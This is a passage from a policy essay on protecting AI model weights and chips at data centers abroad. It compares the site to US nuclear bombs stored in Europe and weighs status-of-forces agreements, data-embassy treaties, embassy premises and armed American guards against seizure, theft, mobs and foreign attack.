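The United States has had to protect nuclear bombs, which are even more dangerous than model weights or chips, on its allies' territory. Kristensen's *“Most” Nuclear Weapon Sites In Europe Do Not Meet US Security Requirements* estimated in 2008 that the United States kept 150 to 240 B61 nuclear bombs in Europe. Most were at American bases. Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands each had some at one of their own air bases, for their own aircraft to drop in a war.

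At these four bases, a US Air Force squadron had custody of the bombs in underground vaults, while the host's forces helped guard the base. The Americans would hand over a bomb only in wartime and with authorization from the top of the US government. The bombs also have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from arming them without a code. President Kennedy ordered such locks for nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied forces were so close to them.

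This is much like the arrangement proposed for the weights, with the host country outside, Americans inside and a code held elsewhere. But a bomb can stay locked for its whole life, while a model has to be unlocked whenever it is serving customers.

Even so, the outer layer was weak. In August 2007, the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for 36 hours and flew them across the United States without the responsible staff knowing. It then ordered a wide review of its nuclear work, in which a team of 30 visited 29 locations and interviewed 822 people, according to the *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008). The team judged nuclear safety and security sound but in need of strengthening. The published summary's only finding about the European bases was that host-nation security varied from country to country.

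The Federation of American Scientists, where Kristensen worked, obtained a fuller version. According to that version, "most sites" needed significant additional resources to meet the Defense Department's security requirements. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis reprinted the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *NATO Nukes Not Secure* (2008). The team found that fences, lighting, support buildings and security systems needed repair at several sites. Some guards were conscripts who served for only nine months. The host countries and NATO required American inspectors to give notice before they arrived.

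Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When It Rains* objected to the press coverage, noting that the review attributed these problems largely to the host nations. That is a fair defense of the Air Force, and the reviewers also praised its teamwork with the hosts. But the finding is less reassuring for anyone planning a data center, because these hosts were close allies guarding nuclear weapons and still left fences in disrepair. A company could at least pay for its own fence and insist on a right to inspect the host's guards without warning.

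The findings are 18 years old, and no theft is known to have followed from the weaknesses. The review recommended looking at consolidation to reduce the differences between sites. Lewis wanted to move all the bombs to two American-run bases, as a first step toward withdrawing them. He feared that a security incident would start a public quarrel and force the United States to remove them in a hurry. Fewer sites would also make model weights easier to guard, though chips are safer from drones if the operator spreads them out, as officials in Abu Dhabi have been considering.

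### What a status-of-forces agreement provides

A US base abroad operates under different rules from an embassy. The example assumes that the host has a status-of-forces agreement with Washington similar to the best-known one, which the NATO countries signed in 1951. The 1951 treaty lets a visiting force police the camps and buildings it occupies by agreement with the host. Its members may carry weapons if their orders authorize it. Outside those sites, its military police need an arrangement with the host's authorities.

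If an American soldier shoots an intruder while on duty, the United States has the first right to prosecute, but a company's guard who did the same would normally face the host country's courts.

The treaty has limits that matter for a data center. It covers troops and the civilians their armed services employ, so a technology company's engineers would need separate terms. Unlike the Vienna Convention, which makes embassies inviolable, the treaty does not make bases inviolable, though in practice the soldiers at the gate decide who comes in. A member can also leave the treaty on one year's notice.

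The host country would have agreed to the base for defense purposes. A site that ran models for American and allied forces would fit those purposes, but a commercial site whose customers included local banks would probably need a new agreement.

### Four legal forms, five dangers

The table shows how the example site would fare against each danger under each legal form. It is based on generous assumptions about each form. The data-embassy column assumes that the host extends a Luxembourg-style treaty to a private company, which Luxembourg refuses to do. The embassy column assumes a special agreement between the two governments. The results are inferences from the treaties and cases, since no known site has tested them.

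| Danger | Ordinary commercial site | Data-embassy treaty | US base | Embassy premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host seizes the site or compels the owner | High risk. Host law applies, and an investment treaty may bring compensation later | Forbidden for the data and equipment, but not for staff. Arbitration may come too late | Low risk while US troops hold the gate. The host can end the agreement | Forbidden, even after relations break down |
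| Host is too weak to help | High risk. Private guards may have to be unarmed | High risk, because the host still supplies the police | Lowest risk. Armed US troops are on site | High risk. A few Marines cannot hold a large site |
| Covert theft | Depends on the company's own controls | The same, though couriers may protect shipments | Somewhat lower risk if the military vets everyone inside | Somewhat lower risk, with cleared staff and protected cargo |
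| Mob | Ordinary policing | Police protection equal to what the host gives itself | Strong defenses, but an obvious place to protest | A special duty to protect, but an obvious place to protest |
| Attack by a third state | Normally a civilian building, with no air defenses of its own | The same | A lawful target in a war, though perhaps with air defenses | Normally a civilian building, with few air defenses |

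The choice of legal form matters most if the host turns against the company, because the host's legal commitments are strongest for an embassy and weakest for a commercial site. It makes little difference to covert theft, since the company has to encrypt the weights, vet the technicians and limit the network whatever the treaty provides. Securing the servers against local contractors should therefore take priority over negotiating inviolability.

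No form does well in the last row. Moving onto the base would improve defenses against drones but also give the neighbor a legal reason to send them.

The host in this example is friendly and has good police, so the second row matters less here than it did in Benghazi. For this site, a data-embassy treaty would be the most useful addition to the technical controls, if the host would agree to one. If the host became weak, the company should remove the weights, and practicing the removal in advance would be sensible.

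### Should armed Americans guard a commercial site?

A company worried by these gaps might ask the US government for soldiers or Marines. The host country would have to agree, since no state may post armed forces in another country without its consent. Many governments already dislike armed private guards, and foreign soldiers at a business would be a bigger request. The host could also withdraw its consent during a dispute, when the company most needed the guards.

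At the hours Marine Security Guards work, staffing ten posts around the site would take 40 to 47 guards, more than the largest embassy detachment has.

American soldiers might also attract the attacks they were meant to prevent. An enemy at war with the United States may lawfully attack its soldiers. Their presence alone should not turn a commercial server hall into a military target, but it would help an attacker argue that the site served the military. Soldiers could also draw protesters who had never heard of the company. Visible troops might, however, deter thieves and small militias.

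The most serious objection is that guards could draw the United States into defending private property. If a militia killed American soldiers at the gate, a president would face pressure to retaliate, whatever the servers were worth. Brookings warns that concentrating training clusters abroad could lead to new US security commitments, much as the world's dependence on Taiwan's chip factories has made Taiwan's safety more important to Washington. Companies might also choose riskier countries if taxpayers paid for the soldiers.

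Supporters could answer that some models are important enough to national security to justify the commitment. That is a good reason to protect the weights, but they need guards only until the company has erased the keys. This takes seven minutes in the example, and strong doors and a small team of responders could hold off attackers for that long. Soldiers would mainly help defend the chips, which the company can insure and replace.

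A trained unit of the host's own police would be better suited to guarding the chips. Each of the SPEAR units that support US embassies costs about $2.5 million a year, less than 0.3% of the price of the example site's chips. The company would still depend on the host to send the unit, but it already depends on the host's police under every form except the base.
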